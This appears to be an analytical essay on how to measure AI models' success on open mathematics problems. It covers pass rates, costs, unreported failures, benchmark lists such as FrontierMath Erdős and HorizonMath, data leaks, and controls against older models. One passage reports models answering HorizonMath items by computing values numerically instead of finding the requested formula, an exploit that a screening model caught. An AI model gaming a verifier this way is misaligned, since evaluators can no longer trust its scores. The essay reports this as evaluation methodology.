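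The results are more uniform than those of most earlier announcements. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Constantin names two results that didn't follow the standard procedure, one about the Riemann zeta function and the other a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The Navier–Stokes run was much harder to compare with anything else because it used 10,000 agents and staff redirected it repeatedly.

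Each successful run used a single prompt, but OpenAI could have made several such runs on each problem. If it made five, and 9.3% of the problems were solved at least once, the average pass rate per attempt could be between about 2% and 9.3%. It would be about 2% if all the problems were equally hard for the model, and 9.3% if the model solved the same problems every time.

OpenAI says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Like the $2,000 figure in August, this is an average over results, so it leaves out the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family of results.

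OpenAI expanded these evaluations because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests, according to Free Press Journal. Open problems are a natural replacement, since no model can run out of them soon. But they are hard to use as a scale, because a list of 4,000 can mix famous conjectures with questions that few people have tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the release included advances related to three of the five Millennium problems that were open at the time, but cautions that this doesn't mean the model solved them.

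The growing size of these releases may also partly reflect an increase in the number of problems tried. OpenAI announced one result in May, ten in August and 372 families in October. If the rumor about August is right, the number of problems tried grew eightfold between August and October, from 500 to 4,000, while the share with a published result grew less than fivefold, from 2% to 9.3%. More than half of the growth in announced results, measured in doublings, would then come from trying more problems. Because the August results were a selection and the lists may have differed in difficulty, even the increase in the share could overstate how much the models improved.

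Google DeepMind had already reported more fully on a smaller search, Aletheia's sweep of 700 Erdős problems, publishing the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

### What a solution proves without a denominator

One reply is that a solution is a discovery no matter how many failures came before it. thezvi criticizes OpenAI for not testing an older model on the ten August problems but still thinks being the first to publish is what counts. Mathematicians don't list their failed projects in their papers either, and readers don't value the theorems less for it.

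If a Lean proof proves the intended statement, failures on 499 other problems don't make it less correct. Medical trials are different, because unpublished failures cast doubt on published successes. If a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of making the drug look effective, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

When checking is imperfect, however, failures also matter for correctness, because some wrong proofs will get through and the number of problems tried helps readers judge how many errors to expect. OpenAI warned in October that some results without a Lean proof could have issues.

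The reply also doesn't extend to claims about how often a model succeeds, or at what cost.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The conjecture is false | One correct disproof |
| The model can solve this problem | One success without help from people |
| The model usually solves this problem | Fresh attempts at the problem |
| The model usually solves problems of this kind | The outcomes, failures included, on a representative list |
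| A solution costs $200 | The cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones |

The first two claims are about what is possible, so they don't require a count of failures, and they can be very important. According to TechSpot, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for OpenAI's October result related to the Riemann hypothesis. His judgment doesn't depend on what happened with the other 4,000 problems. But someone deciding whether to spend $10,000 on their own open problem needs to know how often such attempts work, which can't be learned from a list of successes.

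Developers have reasons to keep failures private, most obviously marketing. thezvi points out that the missing comparison with an older model would have taken more work and made the announcement less impressive, and the same is true of a list of failures. Such a list would also show competitors what the model can't do and which famous problems they could still be first to solve. And some failures are temporary. Brown thought that OpenAI could use far more compute on each problem than it had, so a problem that the model failed to solve in August might have been solved with more compute in September.

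These are fair reasons not to publish every failed attempt in detail, but weak reasons to withhold the total. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 reveals little to a competitor and makes the October release much easier to interpret. The failures may also have scientific value. One reader quoted by thezvi hopes OpenAI is recording everything that went wrong, because that record could be worth more to future mathematics than the successes.

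### What an announcement would have to disclose

Mathematicians have asked for this information. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is a nine-member panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI prompted its creation in response to an open letter from Fields medalists, and consulted it on the October release. Hairer (2026), a member, says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group is independent. Its members are unpaid, no one from the companies joins their discussions, and they have agreed to no limits on what they say in public beyond ordinary confidentiality.

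AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. For each result, AGMAI asks developers to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of the computation. For a large batch of results, it also asks them to report how they chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the models failed to solve. AGMAI would prefer that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI rejected that request, arguing that such tests help it develop research tools faster.

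The phrase "of comparable difficulty" leaves a loophole. Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, so a developer may be tempted to decide afterward that the failures were harder. In the example of 500 problems, the developer could exclude the 480 with the lowest pass rates as not comparable and report a rate of 22.5%. A total for all the problems tried, with a breakdown by source or field, would be harder to manipulate.

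AGMAI's list also doesn't ask for the number of attempts at each problem or for successes that a developer held back. To let readers calculate a pass rate and see what it applies to, an announcement would have to include:

- how the developer chose the problems, and whether it fixed the list before the first attempt
- the number of problems tried, including any that it dropped early
- the number of attempts at each problem, the budget for each attempt and the rule for trying again
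- the number of attempts that ended in an accepted answer, a rejected answer or no answer
- the number of accepted answers that it didn't publish, and why
- the total compute, failures included
- any point at which staff redirected the work or edited an answer.

A developer could report most of this in a short paragraph. For the imaginary 500 problems, it could say that the model tried each one once and solved five (1%), and that the release includes all five solutions. It could add that 20 fresh attempts at each of the five succeeded 39% of the time. Readers would then have both rates and would know that the 1% applies to a new problem from the same source.

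A developer can also let others choose the problems. When OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in First Proof's first round, everyone knew the denominator was ten before seeing any answers.

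## Results on lists of open problems fixed in advance

When evaluators fix a list of problems before the first attempt, readers know the denominator of the pass rate, and nobody can quietly drop the problems that a model fails. First Proof works this way, but its contributors had already solved the problems they submitted. In 2026 several groups drew up lists of unsolved problems.

### FrontierMath Erdős

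Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős on September 1, 2026. Thomas Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in his catalog. He had criticized earlier uses of the catalog as a test for AI, partly because many of its problems were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known methods. For this list, he chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it, and he set no upper limit on difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.

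Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checked that the proof established exactly the statement on the list. The model worked without human help or internet access, but it could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

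A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247, so it scored 2 out of 68, or 3%. The other four models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, scored zero.

Astra nearly scored three. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered the spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Astra disproved problem 1 at a cost of $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that success when they corrected the costs. The correction is imperfect because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, and it might have worked differently if the display had been accurate.

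Two successes in 68 attempts give a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10% for the success rate. Zero in 68 is compatible with rates up to about 4%, so the zeros alone don't show that the other models are worse than Astra. Bloom picked his favorite conjectures, but these figures treat the 68 as random draws from some larger class. The conjectures also overlap. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), and one new insight might settle several of them. Three others state that the answer to a single coloring problem is 5, 6 and 7 respectively, so a proof of any one would settle all three and beat Astra's score.

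The Lean requirement lowers the scores by an unknown amount. The unit distance proof is 1.2 million lines long in Lean. At ten tokens per line, just writing it out would cost about $600 at Astra's public price, twice the budget. A model that finds the 18-page proof half the time could therefore score zero on that problem, unless it found a much shorter formalization.

### More attempts at the same conjectures

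Epoch AI also let Astra retry most of the list, with larger budgets and changes to the scaffold. These attempts don't count toward the benchmark score, but they show how much the pass rate differs between problems, which a single attempt per problem can't show.

The table includes the attempts from the benchmark run and gives costs at Astra's actual prices. It omits seven conjectures that Astra did not attempt repeatedly. Mathematicians call the networks in the table graphs, and a coloring must give linked points different colors.

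| Problem | What Astra proved | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums can be denser than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that are close enough to two-colorable need at most three colors | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | The pairwise sums of n numbers always involve many different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
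| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, some forbidden pattern limits an n-point network to about $n^\alpha$ links | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Nothing | 0 of 172 | |

Of 192 attempts, 14 (7.3%) succeeded. If every attempt had that chance of success, the successes would typically have fallen on about 13 different problems, but they fell on five. All six attempts at problem 74 succeeded, which would have had a chance of about 1.5 in ten million under the same assumption.

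One weakness of this comparison is that Epoch AI chose the number of retries case by case and may have returned more often to problems that Astra had solved. A cleaner test sorts the problems by their results in the benchmark run and counts only the other attempts. Astra solved problems 1, 74 and 126 in that run, if the $405 success counts. In the other attempts, it succeeded 9 times out of 11 on those three problems and twice out of 120 on the rest. If every attempt had the same 8.4% chance of success (11 of 131), the probability of at least nine successes in those 11 attempts would be about one in 100 million. The retries' different budgets and scaffolds are unlikely to explain a gap between 82% and 2%.

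Results can vary between attempts at the same problem, as they did for Problem 548, a conjecture from 1962. Bloom calls Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Astra failed to find it in the benchmark run after spending at least $545, then found it in another attempt for $363, so spending more would not by itself have guaranteed the proof.

After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 and three among its four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem to be essentially the same. A problem that can be solved in several ways should be easier to solve reliably, but five problems are too few to show that this explains the differences in pass rate.

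All ten successes on problems 74 and 126 also cost less than $300. Astra would therefore probably score at least 2 again if Epoch AI repeated the benchmark run with the same model. The wide interval of 0.4% to 10% mostly reflects uncertainty about how Astra would do on other problems of this kind.

### A few solvable problems or a small chance on each

In May 2026, Rybin estimated that GPT-5.5 Pro solves minor open problems in 0.4% of single attempts. He asked whether this means the model can solve 0.4% of the problems or has a 0.4% chance of solving each problem.

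If a model solves four problems on a list of 1,000 with one attempt at each, it may be able to solve only those four, or it may have a 0.4% chance on every problem. The difference matters to anyone considering more attempts. Another 100 attempts at each unsolved problem would yield nothing in the first case and would solve about a third of the list in the second.

Rybin tentatively answered "mostly the former" and wanted more experiments. Astra's repeated attempts support his answer, since most of its successes came from two problems that it solved every time, although those attempts involved a stronger model and harder problems.

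But the split isn't clean, because Astra solved problems 1, 548 and 571 in only some attempts, and some of the 56 unsolved conjectures may be similar. Each of those had only two to five attempts, and three failures in a row are compatible with a pass rate as high as 63%. Most of the 56 can't have a rate near that, or some of the 172 attempts would have succeeded. A few could, but there is too little data to tell which.

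By October 29, the benchmark page for Adamczewski and Bloom's list counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, including the five that Astra had solved. Many of the other 12 solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which used a different model under different rules, so they don't reveal Astra's pass rates on those problems. But they show that a few failures by one model in one scaffold are weak evidence that AI can't solve a problem.

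### The price of a solution

Astra's 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Someone who counted only the cheapest success on each problem could truthfully report that Astra settled five significant open problems for less than $1,600 in total. OpenAI's August figure of roughly $2,000 for ten results was this kind of total.

Counting failed attempts, Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of each solution in the benchmark run at about $10,000, which is the intended cap of $300 per attempt divided by the 3% success rate. Because of the pricing mistake, the 65 attempts that found nothing actually cost about $560 each. The whole run therefore cost about $37,000, or roughly $12,000 for each of the three problems it settled.

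Epoch AI used more than $220,000 of compute across all attempts and solved five problems, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The 14 successful attempts used about $4,600 of that, or 2%.

The next solution may cost even more than $44,000, because the easiest problems on a list tend to be solved first. Epoch AI estimates that the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 for two problems, which leaves about $200,000 for the other three, or $67,000 each. But someone interested in problem 74 could have had a solution for about $160, the average cost of Astra's six. Few individual problems on a list cost close to the list's average.

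### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Solving a problem on Epoch AI's other list of unsolved problems means finding a concrete object or an algorithm, such as a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows. A custom program can test each answer, so Lean is not required. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced a pilot version with 14 problems early in 2026, and the list grew to 50 in July.

Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of importance. The examples below come from the pilot.

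| Tier | Who would care about a solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Specialists; at least two teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old | A bound on the Ramsey numbers of certain graphs |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area, who would be happy with this as typical output | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | The typical mathematician in a broad area such as number theory | A polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃ |
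| Breakthrough | The typical mathematician in any area | An algorithm that tells whether a knot has unknotting number one |

Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem, with up to one million output tokens per run. It publishes no percentage scores, because it retires a problem once someone solves it. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, because even a perfect system might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50 problems. Epoch AI guesses that 10–40% of them have no solution that its programs could accept, since a program can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists.

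In early August, Understanding AI reported that AI had solved three of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. Since then, the count has depended increasingly on who gets the credit. Epoch AI (2026) marked the M₂₃ problem as solved by humans on August 11, because the authors had worked with AI and said they could not clearly separate the contributions. A day later it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, although the report credited three people as well as Claude. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI did not solve alone but that people would probably not have solved without it. It applied the label to several problems and suggests counting them as AI solutions when an analysis has only two categories.

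This makes sense for tracking what AI contributes to mathematics, but it mixes two quantities. A model's pass rate covers only attempts it makes without help, so a problem that three mathematicians solve with Claude over many sessions doesn't count as a success. Nobody knows how many similar collaborations failed, either.

Epoch AI has also removed problems for reasons other than a solution. In July it dropped the knot problem and one other because their checking programs might have missed correct answers. In March it dropped a problem that an AI system had generated a solution to, after deciding that no solution would be publishable in its own right. That may well be true, but judging a problem's importance after AI solves it can only lower the tally. Epoch AI tries to limit such revisions by assigning the lower tier when in doubt.

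### HorizonMath

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a list of 113 problems whose answers programs can check. AI agents searched the literature for candidates, and experts cut the list down. Most of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, or for an object that beats a published record.

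The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%) with one attempt at each. But people had already solved ten of these problems, which were included for calibration. Sol solved seven of those ten and 6 of the 103 open problems, so its pass rate on open problems was 5.8%, about half its overall rate. GPT-5.4 Pro solved five of the calibration problems and three of the open ones, and Sol also solved those three open problems. None of the six open problems Sol solved was in the hardest tier.

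On this list, a model can match a decimal to 20 places without finding a formula, for example by having its program compute the original integral numerically. A second model screens the answers for such shortcuts. It rejected 16 of Sol's numerically correct answers and 43 of GPT-5.4 Pro's. Without this screen, GPT-5.4 Pro's score would have been several times higher.

A model's pass rate on open problems depends on the list. Sol solved 6 of the 103 open problems on HorizonMath (6%) and none of the 68 on FrontierMath Erdős. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose famous conjectures that many people had worked on, and solutions require proofs in Lean. HorizonMath includes little-known constants from physics papers and accepts a formula without a proof.

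### Counting problems instead of attempts

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2, 2026) reported that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved in six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The ranking depends on how often papers mention each problem. The results include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved in November with internal Claude models.

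The 32% figure measures how fast mathematics is changing, and the number of attempts hardly matters for that purpose. It is not a pass rate, because the count includes results by any laboratory or mathematician with any amount of help, and nobody has recorded the failed attempts. If there were 50 attempts at each of the 100 problems, and exactly one succeeded on each of the 32 solved problems, the pass rate would be 32 in 5,000, or about 0.6%.

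FrontierMath Erdős is useful here because both kinds of count exist for the same 68 conjectures.

| Conjectures solved | Solved by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (3%) | GPT-6 Astra | One attempt each, up to $300 |
| 5 (7%) | GPT-6 Astra | All of Epoch AI's attempts up to September 1, over $220,000 |
| 17 (25%) | Anyone | Any method, by October 29 |

The last figure is close to djbinder's 32%, and both are about ten times the rate for a single attempt.

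### How each list came about

No random sample of all unsolved problems in mathematics exists, though Epoch AI would ideally have used one for its Open Problems list. Bloom's list reflects his taste and Erdős's, so it leaves out most of mathematics. FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath include only problems whose answers a program can test, and AI may be unusually good at those. djbinder's ranking favors famous problems, which may be solved sooner than obscure ones of the same difficulty because companies have the most to gain from solving them.

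Choosing problems by a mechanical rule limits the influence of personal taste but can let in odd items. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing agent on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to a public library had formalized in Lean by then. It settled nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the statements included parts and variants of the same problems. The nine belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously solved only four of the seven. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures of uncertain mathematical importance, which software translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

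ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to choose its problems by comparing them in pairs and judging which is more important. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release contains apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems. That is 18%, about twice the share among the 4,000 problems that OpenAI tried. OpenAI may have worked harder on important problems, or the models that rank problems may favor the kinds that other models can solve, so important problems may not be easier.

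Every list of open problems also leaves out those that AI solved before the list was made. People had been trying AI on Bloom's catalog since 2025, and a problem that GPT-5.5 could solve easily would probably no longer have been listed as open by August 2026. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore partly due to the selection. Bloom estimates that his list would have had three to five more problems if he had chosen them before AI solved any of this caliber. AI would then have solved 4–7% of the longer list before Epoch AI ran its first test.

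### What happens as problems fall

Open problems don't stay open for long at the current pace. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) notes that other researchers solved two problems on its list while the paper was being written. A problem may also be listed as open when it has already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 Erdős problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier.

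Keeping solved problems on a list lets later models benefit from the published answers. Removing them makes the list harder. Suppose a model attempts every problem once, and the evaluator then removes the ones it solved. With E for the average over the original list, as before, the model's expected pass rate on the remaining problems is approximately

$$\frac{E[p]-E[p^2]}{1-E[p]}.$$

This is lower than the original average E[p] whenever pass rates differ between problems. In the example with 500 problems and an average pass rate of 1%, the same model would score about 0.6% on the problems left after the first round. Scores could therefore stay flat over time while the models improved.

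The effect would be larger on FrontierMath Erdős. Removing the 17 solved conjectures leaves 51, and Astra failed every attempt at those, so its score would drop from 3% to zero. A later model that solved 2 of the 51 would score 4%, close to Astra's original 3%, even though it had solved two problems that Astra never did.

Epoch AI plans to deal with this by comparing all models on the problems that were still unsolved at the newest model's training cutoff. As of late October, no model it had tested had a published cutoff later than June 2026, when all 68 problems were still unsolved, so the original scores still stand. Once Epoch AI tests models with later cutoffs, it will have to recalculate the old scores for each comparison, and the scores will become less precise as the list shrinks.

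*OpenFrontiers* promises regular updates to the status of its problems, and its authors replaced rejected candidates with problems from a reserve while building the list. Replacing solved problems in the same way would keep a list at full size, but the new problems may be easier or harder than the old ones. ProofAtlas keeps solved problems available with their original ranks, so readers can still see what earlier editions contained.

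Filtering can't undo every leak. Training data may soon include OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October, and a method that solved one Sidon-set problem may help with another that is still open. A later model that used this method to solve the open problem would make a real advance, as would a mathematician who had read the same manuscript. But its task would be easier than Astra's was in August, even if the wording of the problem hadn't changed.

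## Whether a success is due to the new model

To conclude that a new model can do something older models couldn't, we need to know how the older models would have done on the same problem. People tend to draw this conclusion when a new model solves a famous open problem, but often nobody has checked the older models.

### Explanations that don't need a better model

The developer may have spent more compute, written a better prompt or built a better scaffold. It may have tried hundreds of problems until the model solved one, or chosen one that happened to be unusually easy for AI. Older models might have solved the same problem given enough attempts.

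Unequal compute can hide a new model's improvement or, if the new model thinks for longer, create the appearance of one. On No Priors, Brown says that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by only a few percentage points on some published benchmarks, which made people doubt that it was much better. But GPT-5.4 thought for longer at its highest setting, and Brown says the gap was substantial once both had the same thinking time.

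Newer training data could also help a new model. But Scientific American reported on two of OpenAI's August results, and the recent papers they drew on date from 2016 and 2019, so older models could have learned from those papers too.

There is little evidence that anyone had seriously tried older models on the unit distance problem. Aletheia's sweep of the open Erdős problems in December 2025 should have included it but produced no solution to it. A single failure rules out only pass rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

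### Three reproductions

Soon after OpenAI announced its disproof, Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, got one from GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available. Understanding AI says that Ma gave the model "a small hint". The writer Erik Hoel, who read the whole transcript, reports in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* that Ma told the model a disproof already existed, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to expand on one of them. Neither account says how many tries there were or whether the model could search the web, where OpenAI's proof was by then available.

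In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic tried Claude Fable 5 on OpenAI's ten results. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi, Alpöge wrote, "so after 24h i have half of them with fable". Alpöge described the runs as "totally autonomous", with a generic prompt, no internet access and precautions against leaks. The five results come from operator algebras, circuit complexity, quantum games, lattices and convex geometry. Alpöge thought the two models had found essentially the same argument only for the convex geometry result. If OpenAI's proofs had leaked to Fable, more of the arguments would probably match.

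Alpöge works for OpenAI's competitor, and the post gives neither the number of attempts nor their cost. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that Fable was a public model, so people could have used it on these problems before OpenAI's announcement. But Fable isn't an earlier version of Astra, so its successes don't show what OpenAI's previous model, Sol, could do. Mowshowitz reports that Sol later proved another of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, in its ordinary chat interface. He doesn't say whether it could search the web.

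The other reproduction concerns the first problem AI solved on Epoch AI's list of FrontierMath open problems. Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed it as a conjecture in a 2019 paper and had failed to solve it several times. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and the standard version of GPT-5.4 can also solve the problem "at least some of the time" in Epoch AI's scaffold. So the solution didn't depend on anything unique to GPT-5.4 Pro. But all four models came out at around the same time, so the result provides little evidence about models from a year earlier.

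### Hoel's case for controls, and two replies

Hoel calls the unit distance disproof historic but objects to what he sees as OpenAI's implicit claim that its new model is a step up in ability. He argues that OpenAI would need control runs to establish that earlier models could not do the same. Without them, the result might be due to a long search through Erdős problems, an unusually easy problem or slightly better elicitation. He compares Ma's hints to the magic feather that Dumbo, the Disney elephant, thinks he needs to fly. Perhaps the new model differed only in succeeding without such hints.

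He is right that the success alone can't show an improvement, but no experiment can show that an older model could *never* solve a problem. Even many failures would only put an upper limit on its pass rate. A control can support a narrower claim, such as that GPT-5.5 succeeds in fewer than 3% of attempts at $100 each.

Hoel also asked why many more problems weren't being solved if public models were so close. Many more have been solved since, but this doesn't settle the argument, because better models arrived while more people were trying them on open problems.

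According to Hoel, Brown replied that the new model shifts the "intelligence curve" and so makes such discoveries easier. On No Priors, Brown says that someone could have found the disproof with GPT-5.5 before OpenAI did, by asking for a list of strategies and then having the model investigate each one. He guesses that each new release cuts the cost of such a result by a factor of 10 to 100, and sometimes more.

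If that is right, the new model matters even though the old one could have solved the problem. Few people would spend $100,000 on a hunch about one problem out of hundreds, but at $100 each a developer can try them all. There is little evidence for the size of the drop in cost, though. Brown's guess for GPT-5.5 was $1,000 to $100,000. Rybin's *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search* estimates the length of OpenAI's original run, and that estimate implies a cost of at most about $100. These figures suggest that the cost fell by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 1,000 or more, but both are guesses, and the second covers only a run that succeeded. Publishing curves of pass rate against compute for both models would replace the guesses with a measurement.

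Mowshowitz thinks Fable and Sol could have produced at least some of the ten August results if people had already known where to look. Astra could be given many major problems and would solve some of them, which led OpenAI to look. In his view, the reproductions raise the estimate of Fable's and Sol's ability without lowering the estimate of Astra's.

He compares this with Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds security flaws in software. Other models can often find the same flaw when someone shows them the exact lines of code, but they are worse at searching a whole program. The comparison is weaker for mathematics, because finding the right lines is a large part of finding a flaw, whereas an open problem is already stated. OpenAI also had to give Astra each problem. If Alpöge's prompt didn't mention that a solution existed, Fable had the same task as Astra.

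Knowing which problems are solvable mainly saves money. If OpenAI did try about 500 problems, as rumored, a list of the ten solved ones spares the next person 98% of the search. Someone who knows that a solution exists can also sensibly make 20 attempts at one problem, while someone working through 500 may stop after one attempt at each. So Mowshowitz's point matters most when nobody reports the number of attempts, and Alpöge did not report it.

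Fable's five out of ten is also weaker evidence about the gap between the models than it seems. Astra had solved each of these problems at least once, but it can still fail on a new attempt. At the 39% rate from the earlier example of 500 problems, Astra would solve only about four of the ten if it tried each once more. It might also solve all ten. OpenAI reported no repeat runs of Astra on these problems, and no runs of Sol on them.

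Mowshowitz quotes the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who suspects that Astra is not a major advance over Sol and that the ten results came from a concerted elicitation effort. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders don't have enough information to tell.

### How much a hint is worth

Hints can convey that a solution exists, whether to prove or disprove the statement, and which field to use. Each could have helped with the unit distance problem.

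Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered a similar approach to disproving the conjecture. According to Understanding AI, he dropped it because such techniques take a lot of time and often fail. Knowing that a disproof existed would have given him a reason to continue.

It was even less obvious that the conjecture should be disproved rather than proved. Most mathematicians expected Erdős to be right, and not only because of his reputation. In 2023, Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved that the conjecture holds for almost every other way of defining distance in the plane. A model that had learned from this literature would have good reason to look for a proof. Anyone who looked for a disproof still had to think of using algebraic number theory, which few people interested in the problem knew well.

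A simple model shows how these hints add up. Let d be the chance that an attempt tries to disprove the conjecture, f the chance that such an attempt picks the right field, and q the chance that it then completes the argument. If only this route works, the pass rate is

$$p = d \cdot f \cdot q.$$

The numbers below are invented.

| What the prompt reveals | d | f | q | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
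| Nothing | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0.25% |
| The conjecture is false | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The conjecture is false, and algebraic number theory helps | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Two short hints raise the success rate from one in 400 attempts to one in two. A new model that succeeds without the hints could therefore be 200 times as likely to succeed as an older one, or barely better, depending on numbers that nobody has measured for GPT-5.5.

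Ma's prompts didn't name a field, at least in Hoel's description. But choosing which idea to expand can give the model much of the same information as naming one. If the model lists ten ideas and only one leads anywhere, a mathematician who picks that one saves it from trying the other nine.

Hoel points out that a scaffold could automate all this. Nobody knows whether an open problem has a proof or a disproof, but the scaffold can tell half the copies of the model that a proof exists and the other half that a disproof exists. In the example, this raises the average pass rate from 0.25% to about 2.5%. The scaffold can then assign each copy a different idea from the list, so that every idea gets tried.

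Extra compute can therefore replace some hints. Trying both directions takes at most twice the compute, and trying all ten ideas takes ten times as much. So a success with hints is decent evidence that the older model could have succeeded without them using perhaps 20 times the compute, provided that its own list reliably includes the right idea. Extra compute spent this way can't replace a hint that supplies an idea the model would never list.

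Even a generic prompt can contain a hint, because the statement of the problem may reveal the answer. One of the August results is a lower bound of order $n^4/\log n$ on the size of certain arithmetic formulas. Asking an older model to prove that bound tells it that a result this strong can be proved. Asking for the best bound it can prove would reveal less. Alpöge's post doesn't include the wording of the prompt.

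### How published solutions reach later runs

Once a solution is public, a model can find it on the web during an attempt. Turning off internet access prevents this, but it doesn't help if the solution was in the training data, which is a risk mainly for models trained after publication.

Older models are safer in this respect. According to Willison, Fable's knowledge stops in January 2026, four months before the unit distance disproof and seven months before the ten August results. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* gives an example of the effect of such a cutoff. In July, Alpöge used Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement about when polynomial maps can be reversed. A couple of days later, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, and Claude answered that nobody had found one and that the problem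 was still open.

Asking a model about the status of a problem is an easy but unreliable test for leaks, because the model may have learned the key idea from a paper that never mentions the problem. By August 1, OpenAI could list five papers that built on the unit distance disproof, on subjects from sums and products of real numbers to communication complexity. Removing the original proof from a later model's training data would still leave its methods in these papers. Even a news story reporting that Erdős was wrong reveals that the task is to disprove the conjecture rather than prove it.

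Leaks therefore make it hard to measure progress by giving an old problem to each new model. If a model from late 2026 solves the unit distance problem in 90% of attempts, readers can't tell how much of the rise from 50% comes from better reasoning. Running older models on newly solved problems avoids this, as long as the models run offline and haven't been trained further.

### What a fair control would look like

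In a fair control, both models attempt the same problems, including those the new model failed. A test that covers only the new model's successes misses any problems that only the older model can solve. Rerunning a long list takes a lot of compute, but a random sample of the failures is enough. If the new model solved ten problems and failed 490, an evaluator could run both models on all ten and on 49 randomly chosen failures, and count each of the 49 ten times in the average.

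Both models need fresh attempts, since the new model's original success is the reason for running the test. The evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance and use the same verifier for both. Any human graders shouldn't know which model wrote which proof. The evaluator should give both models the problem as it stood before anyone solved it and ask for a proof or a disproof, without mentioning that a solution exists. Neither model should have web access, though both could search a collection of older papers.

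Running the older and newer models in the same scaffold isolates the effect of the model, but the developer may have tuned that scaffold to the newer model. Also running the older model in the best scaffold available for it would show how much of the difference better elicitation can remove.

The control should also cover several budgets, since the older model might, for example, need ten times as much money as the new one to reach the same pass rate.

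| Budget per attempt | New model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5% | 0% |
| $100 | 50% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 95% | 90% |

At $100, only the new model seems to solve the problem reliably, but at $10,000 the two models look almost equal. Either result alone would be misleading. The two curves together show that the new model achieves the same result at a tenth of the cost. Brown describes this kind of shift.

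OpenAI could have run a small control in August by giving Sol the same number of tokens that the ten results took. This would have cost about $2,000, based on OpenAI's own pricing of those tokens at Sol's rates.

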